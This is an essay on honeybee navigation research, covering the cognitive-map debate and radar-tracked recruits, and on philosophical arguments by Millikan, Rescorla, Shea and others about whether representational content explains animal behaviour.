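Biologists no longer seriously dispute that bees use a sun compass and path integration, or that they use the dance for rough direction and distance. They still argue about whether bees combine what they have learned about the terrain into a *cognitive map*. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most investigators agree that, at a minimum, such a map requires an animal to have several locations in one coordinate system, so that it can work out a path between any two of them.

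The standard test is to catch a bee, carry it somewhere else in the area it knows, and release it. Its path integration cannot account for the move, because the bee did not fly there itself. Menzel, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory*, tracked displaced bees by radar. Foragers first flew the course they had been on when captured, and recruits flew the course they had learned from the dance, so both initially went the wrong way. They then searched slowly, with many turns, and finally flew fast and straight either to the hive or to the feeder and then to the hive. These straight flights began all around the hive, including at places too far away for the bees to be guided by the sight of the hive or its immediate surroundings.

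Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, proposed that separate landmark memories and path integration are enough to explain how bees navigate. In the version later experimenters set out to test, a bee remembers the view at each landmark and the vector from there to the hive. If it gets lost, it averages the vectors of the landmarks it recognises. Suppose one landmark is 200 metres east of the hive and another is 200 metres north. The stored vectors are 200 metres west and 200 metres south, so their average is 100 metres west and 100 metres south. A bee midway between the landmarks would reach the hive by following this average, even though it has never linked the landmarks to each other.

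In *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) tested the two proposals by shifting bees' clocks. Stored home vectors depend on the sun compass, so a wrong clock should make them all point the wrong way. A course worked out from a map would depend on the terrain and should be unaffected. The team anaesthetised bees for six hours, which set their clocks back, and then released them in flat country with hardly any visible skyline.

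The anaesthetised bees first flew at an average bearing of 24°, while untreated bees flew at 322°, a difference of 62° in the direction expected if the anaesthetised bees' internal clocks were slow. But 19 of the 24 anaesthetised bees got back to the hive, compared with 11 of the 13 untreated bees, and those that returned took about as long as the untreated bees on the last part of the journey. In a second experiment, with a row of bushes in view, the two groups set off in nearly the same direction (276° and 271°), and 10 of 12 anaesthetised bees and 7 of 8 untreated bees returned.

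The equal rates of return are weaker evidence than they appear, because there were so few bees. Cheeseman and colleagues calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypothesis that the clock-shift had no effect predicted the data 3.54 times as well as the hypothesis that its effect could be anything from nil to devastating. But it did only 1.05 times as well as the hypothesis that the clock-shift lowered the rate of return by at most 20 per cent, which is practically no evidence either way. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that the clock-shift left the bees helpless, but a modest effect remains possible.

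Cheung, Collett and eleven colleagues (2014) objected on other grounds in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*. They pointed out that insects can find their way by comparing the current view with remembered ones and moving to reduce the difference. This needs neither a sun compass nor a map, so a clock-shift would not disrupt it. To see whether the site offered enough visual information, they rebuilt its skyline on a computer and blurred it to a bee's resolution. At two release points, the view matched the remembered view from the feeder best when the bee faced roughly towards the hive. However, both points were from the second experiment, where the bushes were conspicuous, and the more striking result came from the first. Cheung and colleagues reply in effect that bees also see the ground, which the reconstruction left out.

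They also suggest that the anaesthetic may simply have wiped out the home vector. The direction Cheeseman and colleagues predicted from the slow clock happened to match the direction of the feeder, and at least 8 of the 24 anaesthetised bees in the first experiment flew towards the feeder first. Cheeseman and colleagues replied, in *Reply to Cheung et al.*, that a map remains the best interpretation. Fred Dyer, one of the critics, told Scientific American that the study was good evidence against vector addition tied to the sun, but he was not convinced that bees have a map. He seems right, since ruling out one alternative to a map does not rule out another, guidance by views.

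### Recruits in the wrong place

Recruits are a harder test because they have never visited the place they are looking for, so they can't remember the view from it. Wang and colleagues (2023) trained dancers to visit an unscented feeder 384 metres from the hive at a bearing of 60°. They caught recruits leaving the hive, released them at the hive or at one of five other sites, and tracked them by radar.

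If the dance gives only a flying instruction, a displaced recruit should fly 384 metres at 60° from wherever it is released, then search there, at a spot the team called the *virtual feeder*. The real feeder was 333 metres east and 192 metres north of the hive. For a bee released 600 metres east of the hive, for example, the virtual feeder would be 933 metres east and 192 metres north of the hive, and the real feeder would be north-west of the release point.

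Displaced recruits did begin by flying in roughly the direction of the dance. When they went on to search, many moved towards the real feeder. At the two release sites west of it, 17 and 28 per cent of recruits came closer to the real feeder than to the virtual one. At the three sites to the east the figures were 45, 69 and 94 per cent. The team also scored how strongly each part of a search headed for a given place. By this measure, more than half of the recruits in every displaced group made at least one definite run towards the real feeder, compared with 82 per cent of those released at the hive. (Hardly any bee found it. Three of the 47 hive-released recruits landed there, and none of the others did.)

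Wang and colleagues conclude that recruits learn both a course to fly from the hive and a location on their map from a dance. But their results leave some doubt. They tested recruits from a distant hive, which did not know the area. As one would expect, none of these made a run towards the real feeder at one site, but 38 per cent did at the other. The high percentages come from the eastern sites, where the hive, like the real feeder, lay to the west. A bee that drifted homeward while searching would tend to approach the real feeder and move away from the virtual one, whether or not it had learned anything about the feeder's location from the dance. The team excluded the final straight flights home from its analysis, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

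In *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025) tested whether recruits also respond to landmarks along the dancer's route. The dancers had flown north along a gravel road. The team released recruits at the hive, beside a similar road elsewhere, or on level grassland 185 metres from that second road. All 21 recruits released at the hive first flew a straight course, as did 19 of 24 at the second road and 12 of 21 on the grass. The last two proportions do not differ significantly. The two groups' searches differed more clearly. Bees released at the second road searched along it and a parallel one, while those released on the grass mostly stayed near the release site.

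To rule out the possibility that bees just like to follow roads, the team reanalysed earlier flights and found that recruits from a distant hive did not follow the road when released at the same spot. But these recruits made hardly any directed flights at all, so the reason could also be that they didn't know the area. Recruits whose dancers had crossed grassland are a better comparison. They ignored another road when released there. They did search partly along the road at the spot used in the main experiment, but the feeder they had learned about stood on that road, so the results from this group are inconclusive.

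Randolf Menzel co-authored all the radar studies of displaced bees described here, from 2005 to 2025, and independent groups have done little to test them so far. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* describes a possibility between a full map and a set of unconnected memories, which it calls a vector map. A vector map would contain several fixed points and the vectors that link them, but no common coordinates for the whole area. The stored vectors that Patel and colleagues found in bumblebees could form the basis of one. Wang and colleagues (2023) doubt that home vectors tied to landmarks would steer a displaced recruit towards a feeder it has never visited, but they leave open whether someone could build a model that does this without an ordinary geometrical map.

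## What is gained by saying that a bee's dance represents a place?

Experiments have shown much about what the waggle dance correlates with and what recruits do after following one. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that the dance also represents the location of the food, and she has used it as one of her main examples since the 1980s. Her theory is a form of *teleosemantics*, a family of theories in which a state's content depends on functions acquired through selection or learning. If content explains anything about a simple animal, it should do so here, because researchers can observe the sender, the signal and the receiver.

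### Millikan's account

The theory starts with *proper functions*. Roughly, a thing's proper function is what earlier things of its type did that explains why the type still exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and so helped hearts proliferate. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, so it counts as failing.

An item can also get a function from the mechanism that makes it. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, illustrate this with a chameleon. The mechanism that changes the chameleon's colour has the function of matching its skin to whatever it is sitting on. A particular skin pattern therefore has the function of hiding the chameleon, even if no chameleon has ever displayed that pattern before. Similarly, a dance can have a function even if no bee has ever danced at exactly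 that angle for exactly that long.

Next, Millikan distinguishes the *producer*, which makes a representation, from the *consumer*, which responds to it. The dancer is the producer, and the recruits are the consumer, or more exactly the mechanisms inside them that turn a dance into a direction of flight. These mechanisms have the function of getting bees to food. Mann and Pain explain that dancing and following could evolve to suit each other because dancers and recruits belong to one colony and so have the same evolutionary interests.

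What the dance represents depends on how recruits reached food on the past occasions that explain why these mechanisms were selected. Millikan calls a minimal, general explanation of those successes a *Normal explanation*, and the conditions it has to mention *Normal conditions*. She capitalizes the N to show that these conditions needn't be usual. A sperm can perform its function only if it meets an egg, and hardly any sperm do. Likewise, even if most recruits failed to reach the food, as most of those tracked by Riley's team did, the Normal explanation would still concern the successes.

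The Normal conditions include food where the recruit searches, but also enough oxygen to fly. Millikan excludes the oxygen with a *mapping rule*, under which changes in the dance correspond to changes in what it represents. On the Australian campus where Srinivasan's team filmed dances, turning the run 10° clockwise corresponds to food 10° further clockwise around the hive, and lengthening it by 188 milliseconds corresponds to food 100 metres further away. No change in the dance corresponds to a change in oxygen. A dance's content is the condition that the rule assigns to it, here that there is food at a certain place.

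On Millikan's theory, a dance can represent one place even when food at another would make a particular flight succeed. When Wang and colleagues released recruits away from the hive, the course and distance from the dance led to a new spot, the virtual feeder. A dish of syrup there would have fed a recruit, but the dance would still have represented the place at that course and distance from the hive. This is because the general explanation of how dances have led bees to food is about flights that start from the hive.

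Millikan counts the dance as a *pushmi-pullyu representation*, one that both describes and directs. It describes the food as being at a particular place and directs recruits to go there.

### Rescorla's criticism

Michael Rescorla's chapter in the same volume, "Millikan on Honeybee Navigation and Communication", disputes the explanatory value of attributing truth conditions to bees. In Ryder and colleagues' summary, Rescorla starts from Millikan's own view that representations are theoretical posits. A posit needs to improve some explanation, and he argues that truth conditions do so in scientific psychology but not for bees or bacteria. Bees and people both have states that map onto the world in a useful way, but Rescorla thinks this similarity may be superficial, and that having truth conditions is probably quite different from having such a mapping.

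Rescorla, quoted in Artiga's *Liberal Representationalism* (2016), observes that ethologists often write that the dance encodes spatial information or that bees navigate with mental "symbols". Following the philosopher Tyler Burge, he argues that we can "easily paraphrase" such talk in terms of reliable correlations, biological functions and so on. He takes the same view of bacteria that use tiny internal magnets to find water without oxygen. If a magnet points the wrong way, one can call its orientation inaccurate, but Rescorla thinks this adds nothing to a biochemical explanation of how the bacterium moves.

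The passage treats the dance and the bee's inner states together, but they differ in a way that matters to Millikan's theory. The producer and consumer of a dance are different animals, whereas it is much less obvious that one part of a bee's brain records a vector and another part reads it. Peter Godfrey-Smith, another contributor to the volume, raises this doubt about rats' internal maps, since one computational model of them has no map-reader distinct from the map. Millikan accepts that producers and consumers may share parts and that no separate reader is needed. Still, the dance fits her theory better, so if Rescorla's paraphrase works for the dance, it probably works for the inner states too.

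Millikan replied that she has tried in much of her work to show that there is no gulf between bees and people. She also complained that Rescorla and Burge want her to show that truth conditions explain something about bees *as they do in psychology*, but never say, without circularity, what truth conditions explain in psychology. She holds that the truth conditions of an animal's states explain how its behaviour fits its surroundings, and that they also allow for a state that fails to map onto anything.

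The complaint is fair, because nobody can meet a standard that the critic hasn't stated. But Millikan's positive claim gives Rescorla an easy answer. If having a truth condition consists in having a correspondence with the right history of selection, he can cite everything Millikan does by citing the correspondence and its history.

Artiga thinks this fact defeats the objection. One complete explanation makes another superfluous only if the two are independent. A complete meteorological explanation of why it rained in Paris makes an appeal to God's intentions superfluous, but it doesn't do the same to an explanation in terms of water just because it mentions H₂O, since water is H₂O. If teleosemantics is true, being a representation *is* standing between a producer and a consumer with the right functions, so an explanation that cites the functions doesn't make one that cites the representation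 superfluous. Artiga argues that anyone who thinks otherwise has assumed that teleosemantics is false.

I find it hard to fault the logic, but it gives content only the explanatory value that functions already had. It also gives someone who doubts the identity no reason to accept it, and Mann and Pain quote Rescorla as saying that the burden of proof lies with those who think such a correspondence suffices for truth conditions. Artiga's fallback is that representation might be a useful concept in central cases without improving the explanation in every case. That would allow bees to have representations, but Artiga would have to admit that nothing about bees requires them.

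### One flight, explained twice

Suppose a forager finds nectar 300 metres from the hive at a bearing of 60°. It dances while the sun is at 135°, and a recruit follows the dance, flies out and feeds. An explanation without content might run as follows.

Because of its flight and the sun's position, the dancer made runs 75° to the left of vertical, each lasting about 660 milliseconds. These runs affected the recruit's nervous system, causing the recruit to fly about 300 metres at a bearing of 60° and then search. When a forager makes such runs with the sun at 135°, there is usually nectar near that spot, because foragers dance after finding nectar and their flights determine their dances. Bees respond to dances this way because the response helped earlier colonies collect food. There was nectar near the spot, and the recruit found it.

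The same explanation with content is much shorter.

> The dance represented nectar 300 metres away at 60°. The recruit flew to the place that the dance represented, as bees have evolved to do. The dance was true, so the recruit found nectar.

The explanation with content has some advantages, but the longer one has something to set against each of them.

| What content adds | What the explanation without content offers instead |
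|---|---|
| One pattern that fits every successful dance, whatever the place | A mapping rule that covers every dance |
| A judgement about this dance, not about how often such dances go with nectar | The fact that there was nectar where the rule locates it |
| A standard that the dance could have failed to meet | The function that dances have acquired through selection |
| A reason for the recruit's success, namely that the dance was true | The nectar at the place where the recruit searched |

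The mapping rule is short enough to state in full. If the sun is at bearing s, and the run points a degrees clockwise from vertical and lasts t milliseconds, then on that Australian campus the food lies at

bearing = s + a

distance in metres = (t − 95.91) / 1.88

In the example, a is −75, so the bearing is 135 − 75 = 60°, and the distance is 564.09 / 1.88, or about 300 metres. Anyone who knows the rule can work out the bearing and distance for any dance without calling the dance true.

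Now suppose the forager fills up at a feeder in the same place, and an experimenter moves the feeder 200 metres away while the forager is flying home. The forager dances as before. Here is the explanation of what happens next without appeal to content.

The dancer's flight led to the same waggle runs as before, and these sent the recruit to the same spot. There is usually food near the spot when foragers make such runs, but this time someone had moved the food, so the recruit found nothing.

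With content, it becomes the following.

> The dance represented food 300 metres away at 60°. The food was gone, so the dance was false. The recruit acted on it and went to the wrong place.

Attributing content to the dance helps identify what went wrong here. Both bees behaved normally, but the dance misrepresented where the feeder was. Attributing content also distinguishes this failure from others. If the feeder had stayed where it was but the recruit's internal clock had been slow, the dance would have been accurate, but the recruit would have flown in the wrong direction.

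Correlations alone don't provide this diagnosis. Dances usually go with both food at the indicated place and floral scent on the dancer's body. A dance for an unscented feeder breaks the second regularity, but nobody thinks this makes the dance false. To explain why missing food is an error and missing scent is not, we have to say what dances are for, and that function comes from their history of selection. So content improves on an explanation that cites only correlations and mechanism, but it is hard to see what it adds to one that also includes functions.

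The case is harder for Millikan if the experimenter moves the feeder just *after* the dance. The recruit makes the same flight and finds the same empty spot. Millikan describes the rule as relating a dance to the current location of nectar, which suggests that this dance was true but has gone out of date. But recruits need nectar when they arrive, not when they set off, so one could argue that the dance was about the near future and was false. As far as I can see, no fact about the recruit's flight depends on which reading is right.

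### Is truth a dormitive virtue?

In 1996, Godfrey-Smith raised a different worry, that Millikan's explanations of success can look empty. In a play by Molière, a candidate doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, meaning a power to put people to sleep. Millikan's explanations can look circular in the same way. If the content of a dance is defined as the condition under which the recruits' response succeeds, then saying that a recruit succeeded because the dance was true means that it succeeded because the condition for its success was met.

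The worry is too strong as it stands. The content of a dance comes from past successes, not from the flight that needs explaining, and a true dance doesn't guarantee success, since a bird may eat the recruit on the way. Saying that the dance was true also means saying that there was nectar at a particular place, which might have been false. But then the nectar explains the recruit's success, and it is unclear what calling the dance true adds to the explanation.

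In *Consumers need information* (2007), Shea tried to repair Millikan's theory. According to Millikan's reply, he objected that she defines content only by what makes the consumer's response succeed and ignores how the representation came about. He proposed an *input condition*, which requires a simple representation to also carry correlational information. With this condition, the relation between dance and food involves more than the success it is supposed to explain.

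An example with invented numbers shows why this might help. Suppose nectar is found at 2 per cent of randomly chosen spots but at 80 per cent of the spots that correspond to a dance. About two of every 100 bees that fly to random spots will find nectar, compared with about 80 of every 100 that follow dances precisely. The correlation explains why following dances is worthwhile. Someone who knew everything about the recruits but nothing about how dances come about could not have predicted that correlation.

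Millikan denies that explaining success by truth requires natural information, because representations can be true by accident. In her reply to another critic, Karen Neander, someone concludes from mistaken evidence that Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. The belief is not a natural sign of Dennett's whereabouts, but anyone who acts on it will find him. Similarly, a bee that has flown six metres through a patterned tunnel near the hive may dance as if it had flown 184 metres outdoors. If flowers happen to grow at the corresponding spot, a recruit can feed there, even though the dancer's visit to the feeder had nothing to do with those flowers.

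She does allow that simple representational systems use natural information, but she thinks the relevant kind is *locally recurrent*, meaning roughly that the sign holds only within some range of places and times. This suits the dance well, because a run of a given duration corresponds to different distances in different surroundings.

Millikan seems right that whether an individual recruit finds food depends on where the nectar is, not on how often dances are accurate. Shea seems right that the correlation explains why following dances benefits recruits. Millikan's theory depends on that correlation too, because the recruits' response would probably not have spread if dances had been true only by accident. She can say that selection required enough true dances, and that natural information explains how the foragers produced them. But neither answer gives content anything to explain beyond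 what the correlation, the location of the nectar and the history of selection together explain.

### Do signals carry information?

Biologists have a similar argument about *information*. The dominant view in the study of animal behaviour is that signals convey information from senders to receivers, which then act on it. Critics regard this as a metaphor and prefer to describe how signals influence receivers. One critic, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, allows in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior* that saying the dance conveys information is useful in casual conversation, but holds that such expressions "add nothing to an explanation in terms of natural selection".

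If conveying information means providing a correlation that receivers use, then the bee's dance conveys information, and this explains why recruits fly where they do. According to *How Animals Communicate*, the sceptics Adrian Wenner and Patrick Wells conceded that dances correlate with the distance and direction of food, but thought that this was a kind of accident and that recruits search for odours. The dispute was therefore about whether recruits use the correlation. This was a substantive question, and later experiments showed that they do.

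Skinner's own explanation needs information in this sense. Selection could favour following a dance only if followers got closer to food, and they got closer because dances correlate with where food is. Describing the dance as influence doesn't remove that need. A sudden loud call might startle almost any animal, but nothing about a run 75° to the left of vertical would by itself make a bee fly at a bearing of 60°. Bees must have evolved that response, partly because of the correlation between dances and food locations.

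None of this requires signals to be true or false. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau argues that they are, using the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. He holds that a call is true when the response to it would be appropriate to the monkey's survival. This is close to Millikan's account, which is the most influential teleosemantic treatment of animal signals according to *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*. But a biologist could explain a wasted climb equally well without calling the alarm false, by saying that a monkey gave the leopard call when there was no leopard and explaining why monkeys respond to such calls.

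### Ants on stilts

Content may be more useful to researchers who don't yet have an explanation. *The Meaning of Meaning in Insect Navigation Research* (Dhein 2021) examines how scientists come to ascribe content to insects and what they do afterwards. Its main case is Rüdiger Wehner's research on desert ants (*Cataglyphis*). A forager wanders in search of food and then takes the most direct route back to its nest. Wehner hypothesised early on that it does this by path integration, which implies that the ant somehow records how far it has travelled and in what direction.

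Once the evidence supported path integration, researchers asked which physical cues the ants use. In the "stilts and stumps" experiments of 2006 and 2007, they tested whether ants measure distance with something like a step counter by changing the length of ants' legs after the walk out from the nest. If the hypothesis is right, an ant that walked ten metres to the food in 1,000 steps of one centimetre should take about 1,000 steps back. On stilts that lengthen its steps to 1.5 centimetres, it would walk 15 metres, well past the nest. On stumps that shorten its steps to 0.6 centimetres, it would stop after six metres. The ants overshot on stilts and undershot on stumps, as the hypothesis predicted.

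Dhein concludes that researchers are justified in ascribing content to a process when it reliably achieves a difficult goal, such as bringing an ant straight home after a winding search. Unlike in Millikan's account, the evidence concerns what the process achieves now, not why it evolved. Dhein also argues that ascribing content helps scientists to form hypotheses and compare species. The hypothesis that ants record distance led researchers to look for a cue that varies with distance, and then for the parts of the ant that are sensitive to it. Ants and bees both measure distance, but ants rely on their steps and bees on image motion, so a description of the two mechanisms alone would make them look unrelated.

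That is a real gain, but Egan could accept it, because a way of talking can guide research without being part of the resulting theory. The comparison between species is harder for her to dismiss, since it is part of what scientists claim about insects, not just how they study them. But scientists could still make the comparison by saying that each mechanism has a state that correlates with distance travelled, and that the animal uses this correlation to navigate.

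Dhein's work on the dispute over cognitive maps also shows that ascriptions of content can be quite precise. Dhein (2023) rejects the suggestion, made in Rescorla's chapter and elsewhere, that the dispute persists because of confusion about definitions. The rival groups largely agree about what would count as a map. Dhein (2021) attributes their disagreement to different standards for justifying claims about how an insect's representational contents interact. Such claims can have testable consequences, such as whether a displaced recruit will search at the virtual feeder or fly to the real one. But these predictions are about where the bee will go given what its inner states correlate with and how they combine, and researchers can test them without deciding whether any of those states is true.

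## Can content explain why behaviour succeeds or fails?

Dretske thought that content explains behaviour only if what a state indicates makes a difference to what the animal does. It is hard to see how it could, because a nerve cell excites a muscle in the same way whatever its firing indicates. In 1988 he proposed solving this problem by asking how the cell came to control the muscle.

### Triggering and structuring causes

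Suppose an animal is learning to reach for peanuts. One state in its brain tends to occur when there is a peanut on the left, and another when there is one on the right. At first neither state affects its reaching. But reaching left during the first state usually gets it a peanut, and the reward strengthens the connection between that state and that movement. From then on, the state is a *triggering cause* of reaching left. The fact that it indicated a peanut on the left is a *structuring cause*, because it explains why the state now triggers this movement and not some other. (Similarly, flicking a switch triggers a lamp, but to explain why it doesn't start the fan, one has to mention how an electrician wired the room.)

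On this theory, learning also gives the state the function of indicating a peanut on the left, and this function fixes its content. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) calls the solution ingenious but argues that it cannot provide both determinate content and a realistic account of error.

An invented example shows the difficulty. While a young bird learns to catch insects, a certain inner state occurs 50 times. A small dark moving speck is present all 50 times, something edible 45 times and a housefly 30 times. If a state indicates only what it correlates with perfectly, this one indicates only a speck. Its content is determinate, but the state was never false during the learning period, even the five times the bird snapped at something inedible. It could be false only later, in different surroundings. Buckner finds this unrealistic, because animals make mistakes while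 they are learning, and experts keep improving for decades.

If indication requires only a weaker correlation, the state can be false during learning. But then it indicates a speck, food and a housefly, all to different degrees, and each of these also correlates with the reward to some degree. Reinforcement depends only on how strong these correlations are, so it doesn't single out one condition as the content. Buckner looks to the animal's future instead, and identifies a state's content with whatever the animal tends to track better as it learns from its failed predictions. Shea still looks to the past, but favours the condition that success causally depended on.

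Ramsey objects that Dretske's theory applies too widely, since even a rifle's firing pin would have content. In other ways the theory is too narrow. Dretske denied that content explains behaviour when natural selection, rather than learning, has wired the state to the movement. By this standard, content would not help explain how recruits respond to a dance, because that response evolved. Shea disagrees, and there does seem to be little reason for the restriction. Bees came to follow dances because dances correlated with food, much as the animal came to reach left because its inner state correlated with peanuts. The theory also works best when a single state controls a single movement, but brains usually combine many states before an animal acts.

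### Shea's theory

Even if Dretske is right about the peanuts, he has explained only why the animal reaches left. It reaches left in the same way when someone has taken the peanut. Shea wants to explain why the animal succeeds when the peanut is there and fails when it is gone. He proposes that correct representation explains the success and misrepresentation explains the failure.

He claims only that content allows a better or clearer explanation of behaviour, not that behaviour can't be explained without it. An explanation that uses content has to improve on what he calls a *factorized* explanation, which adds to the wiring diagram an account of how the surroundings affect the animal's senses and how its movements change the surroundings.

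Only some outcomes count as successes. Shea calls them *task functions*, and an outcome has to meet two conditions to be one:

- **Robustness.** The system produces the outcome in response to a range of different inputs, and in a range of different external conditions that affect its chances.
- **Stabilisation or design.** Producing the outcome in the past contributed to the evolutionary success of such systems, to a learned disposition to produce it, or to the survival of the individual organism. Alternatively, someone designed the system to produce it.

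A mountain chickadee that returns to food it has hidden meets both conditions. It can find the food from many starting points, and finding hidden food has kept it alive, rewarded its learning and helped its ancestors to breed. A ball that constantly shakes itself would also reach the bottom of a rough crater from many starting points. But reaching the bottom is not a task function, because the ball shakes whatever the input.

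To have content, a system must also achieve the outcome using inner states that bear *exploitable relations* to the world. These are either correlations that hold for a single reason throughout the region where the system relies on them, or structural correspondences like the one between a map and the ground. The steps from one inner state to the next must make sense given these relations, so that together the steps amount to an algorithm for the task.

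Shea describes a simple machine that moves along a line to a charging point. One inner state, r, correlates with the machine's position, and another, t, with the position of the charger. The machine subtracts r from t to get δ, which correlates with the distance left to travel, and it sets its speed accordingly. Reaching the charger is a task function, because the machine can do it from many positions and has kept running by doing it. In this example, the charger is 10 metres along the line:

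| Situation | Actual position | r | t | δ = t − r | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting off | 4 m | 4 | 10 | 6 | The machine moves on |
| Arriving | 10 m | 10 | 10 | 0 | It stops at the charger |
| A fault makes r too high by 2 | 8 m | 10 | 10 | 0 | It stops 2 m short |

In the last row, r misrepresents the machine's position and δ misrepresents the distance to the charger, but t is still correct. Errors spread only forwards through the calculation. Shea argues that his theory predicts such patterns because it assigns contents to real inner states and not just to the machine as a whole, and he counts this as an advantage. But a critic who knows which position each value of r normally goes with could predict the same pattern from the arithmetic.

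### Clustering and bridging

Shea has two arguments that content improves explanations. In one, he argues that robustness, stabilisation and inner states with exploitable relations tend to occur together for a reason. Selection and learning preserve outcomes that benefit an animal, and they also tend to make the animal better at achieving those outcomes when circumstances vary. Having inner states that track the circumstances is a good way to do that.

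If these properties form a natural cluster, researchers who find it in a system know what else to expect. They might expect the system, for instance, to weigh different sources of information against each other or to keep track of an object while its appearance changes. By contrast, they can infer very little else about something from knowing that it is a physical object weighing less than 10 kilograms.

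The argument is plausible, but Shea supports it mainly by explaining why the properties should occur together and pointing to the achievements of psychology, not by measuring how often they do. Some of the properties also sometimes occur without the others. For example, natural selection has made the development of an animal's sex robust by providing backup mechanisms, but these don't involve representations.

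His other argument is about *bridging*. Suppose a distal condition can affect an animal's senses in three ways, all of which produce the same inner state. That state can lead to any of three movements, each of which achieves the same distal outcome. A factorized explanation describes the nine possible routes from condition to outcome as separate cases, and leaves out that the inner state connects one distal condition with one distal outcome.

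Shea compares this to watching a teenager play a game on a phone without seeing the screen. The player's thumb movements seem random, but they make sense to anyone who can see the game. A rifle has no such hidden pattern, because each step in the firing mechanism corresponds to exactly one step in any explanation that mentions content.

Egan agrees that a description limited to the senses and muscles would miss the distal pattern. But she points out that one can describe the pattern by saying the inner state correlates with the condition and the outcome. The three inputs all produce the same inner state, so that state connects them whether or not anyone gives it a content. This seems right. Bridging shows that an explanation of an animal's success has to mention things beyond its body, but an explanation that cites only correlations can do that too.

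### A monkey, some bacteria and a thermostat

Shea's best example is a monkey that learns to choose whichever of two buckets holds more objects. Humans and other animals have a system for estimating quantities, and activity in the brain's parietal cortex correlates with the number of items. The monkey distinguishes the objects in each bucket, registers their number, compares the two totals and reaches for the bucket with more. Choosing that bucket is a task function because it has brought the monkey rewards.

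The numbers matter more here than the details of what the monkey sees. The same number of objects can produce many different patterns on the retina, and the system also responds to a series of sounds. The monkey may reach for a bucket in different ways, depending on where it is. Describing each light pattern and muscle contraction would obscure what these choices have in common.

The number of objects also predicts when the monkey will make mistakes. Two numbers are easier to compare when the difference between them is larger relative to their total. This ratio is 5/15, or a third, for 5 and 10 objects, 5/35, or a seventh, for 15 and 20, and an eleventh for 5 and 6. The monkey should therefore make the most mistakes with 5 and 6, a pattern that would be hard to find in a list of retinal images.

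Suppose there are six objects on the left and five on the right, but the activity for the left bucket is at the level that normally goes with four. The monkey reaches right and gets no reward. According to Shea, it failed because its brain misrepresented the number on the left. Someone who wants to avoid content can say that the activity was at the level for four when there were six objects, and that the monkey had learned to follow this activity because it usually led to the fuller bucket. This explanation uses the same inner states and numbers as Shea's, and it doesn't require a list of retinal images either.

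Magnetotactic bacteria, which Rescorla discusses, are a contrasting case. An internal magnet aligns each bacterium with the Earth's magnetic field, which sets the direction in which it swims. Dretske and Millikan both use the example. The behaviour has an evolved function, but according to Shea it isn't robust in the required sense, because only one chain leads from field to alignment to direction of movement. (Even dead bacteria line up with the field.) He concludes that the magnet has no content, and that describing it as if it did would not improve the explanation.

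Shea also imagines a thermostat with two sensors, one for sunlight and one for thermal expansion. It controls a radiator valve and an air vent, so it can respond to the warming effect of sunlight and keep a room's temperature slightly steadier than an ordinary thermostat could. It has a designed task, some robustness and inner states that correlate with conditions in the room. On Shea's theory it therefore has content, but that content explains little or nothing that a simple causal description does not.

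The example shows that content, as Shea defines it, doesn't guarantee a better explanation, and Shea accepts this. He claims that content improves explanations in many cases, and that it helps more as systems become more robust and more complex. Whether a state has content is a fact about the system, separate from how much the content explains.

The bee lies somewhere between the thermostat and the monkey. Shea counts reaching distant flowers as a task function, since foragers use several inputs before they dance and bees reach foraging sites despite wind and obstacles. The dance also involves bridging, since it indicates the same place whether the forager flew straight there or made a detour. But most of the recruits that Riley's team tracked never found the feeder, so they robustly reached roughly the right area but did not robustly find food. As with the monkey, one can describe the whole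 pattern without content, here by using the mapping rule.

### Is content just a convenient label?

A critic might accept all these facts but explain behaviour by citing correlation, structural correspondence and function directly. If the critic cites these properties one by one, Shea objects that the explanation is needlessly complicated and misses that the properties tend to occur together. If the critic accepts that they form a cluster but refuses to call it representation, Shea replies, as mentioned earlier, that the disagreement is only about a word.

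Egan denies this. She thinks the cluster explains success and failure without content, and that "represents" is "shorthand" for only some of the facts in it, namely robust correlations between inner states and distal conditions.

Shea replies that such correlations may explain *how* an animal produces an outcome robustly, but they don't determine which outcomes are successes. He illustrates this in his book with two monkeys that lightning has created by chance in a swamp. Whenever they see a grape, the first reaches for it and the second reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. Both do this robustly, and the inner states of each correlate with where its hand will go. Shea argues that at the moment they are created, neither is getting anything right or wrong. Grasping grapes counts as a success only once the first monkey has eaten some and this has helped it to survive and to learn.

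We can say that the second monkey is missing the grape from the start only if we assume that it is supposed to get the grape, and nothing in its correlations or history establishes that yet. Shea therefore seems right that correlations alone cannot explain success as success, because they can predict where the monkey's hand will end up but not whether it should end up there.

This doesn't settle his dispute with Egan, because she can also cite the history of survival and learning that makes grasping the grape a success. Even if "represents" is shorthand for the whole cluster and not just for the correlations, it may not refer to anything beyond that cluster.

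Shea's point about complexity helps him only a little. On his theory, a state has content because many conditions hold, so replacing a description of those conditions with one word shortens the explanation but doesn't simplify the facts. Still, a single name can be useful when the conditions it covers reliably occur together. A doctor who says that a child has measles conveys more than a list of the symptoms seen so far, because the diagnosis also lets us predict what will happen next. If Shea is right that the conditions for content cluster like this, calling a state a representation can be informative in the same way. But the doctor could make the same predictions if the disease had another name, and a critic can call the cluster something other than "representation".

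That critic would still need to distinguish the trials on which the monkey's inner state matches the number of objects from those on which it doesn't. Matching would then play the same role in the critic's explanations as truth does in Shea's. So Shea shows that content explains more than correlation alone. He may also show that it is better to treat correlation and function as parts of a single cluster than to cite them separately. But on his theory the cluster is what gives a state its content, so he doesn't show, and could hardly show, that content explains anything beyond the cluster.

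### Objections from Rupert and Krakauer

According to Shea, Robert Rupert objects that the theory takes too narrow a view of cognitive science, which explains many things besides success and failure. Rupert suggests that the field really aims to explain any behaviour that departs from the null hypothesis, which is roughly what one would expect if the factor under study had no effect.

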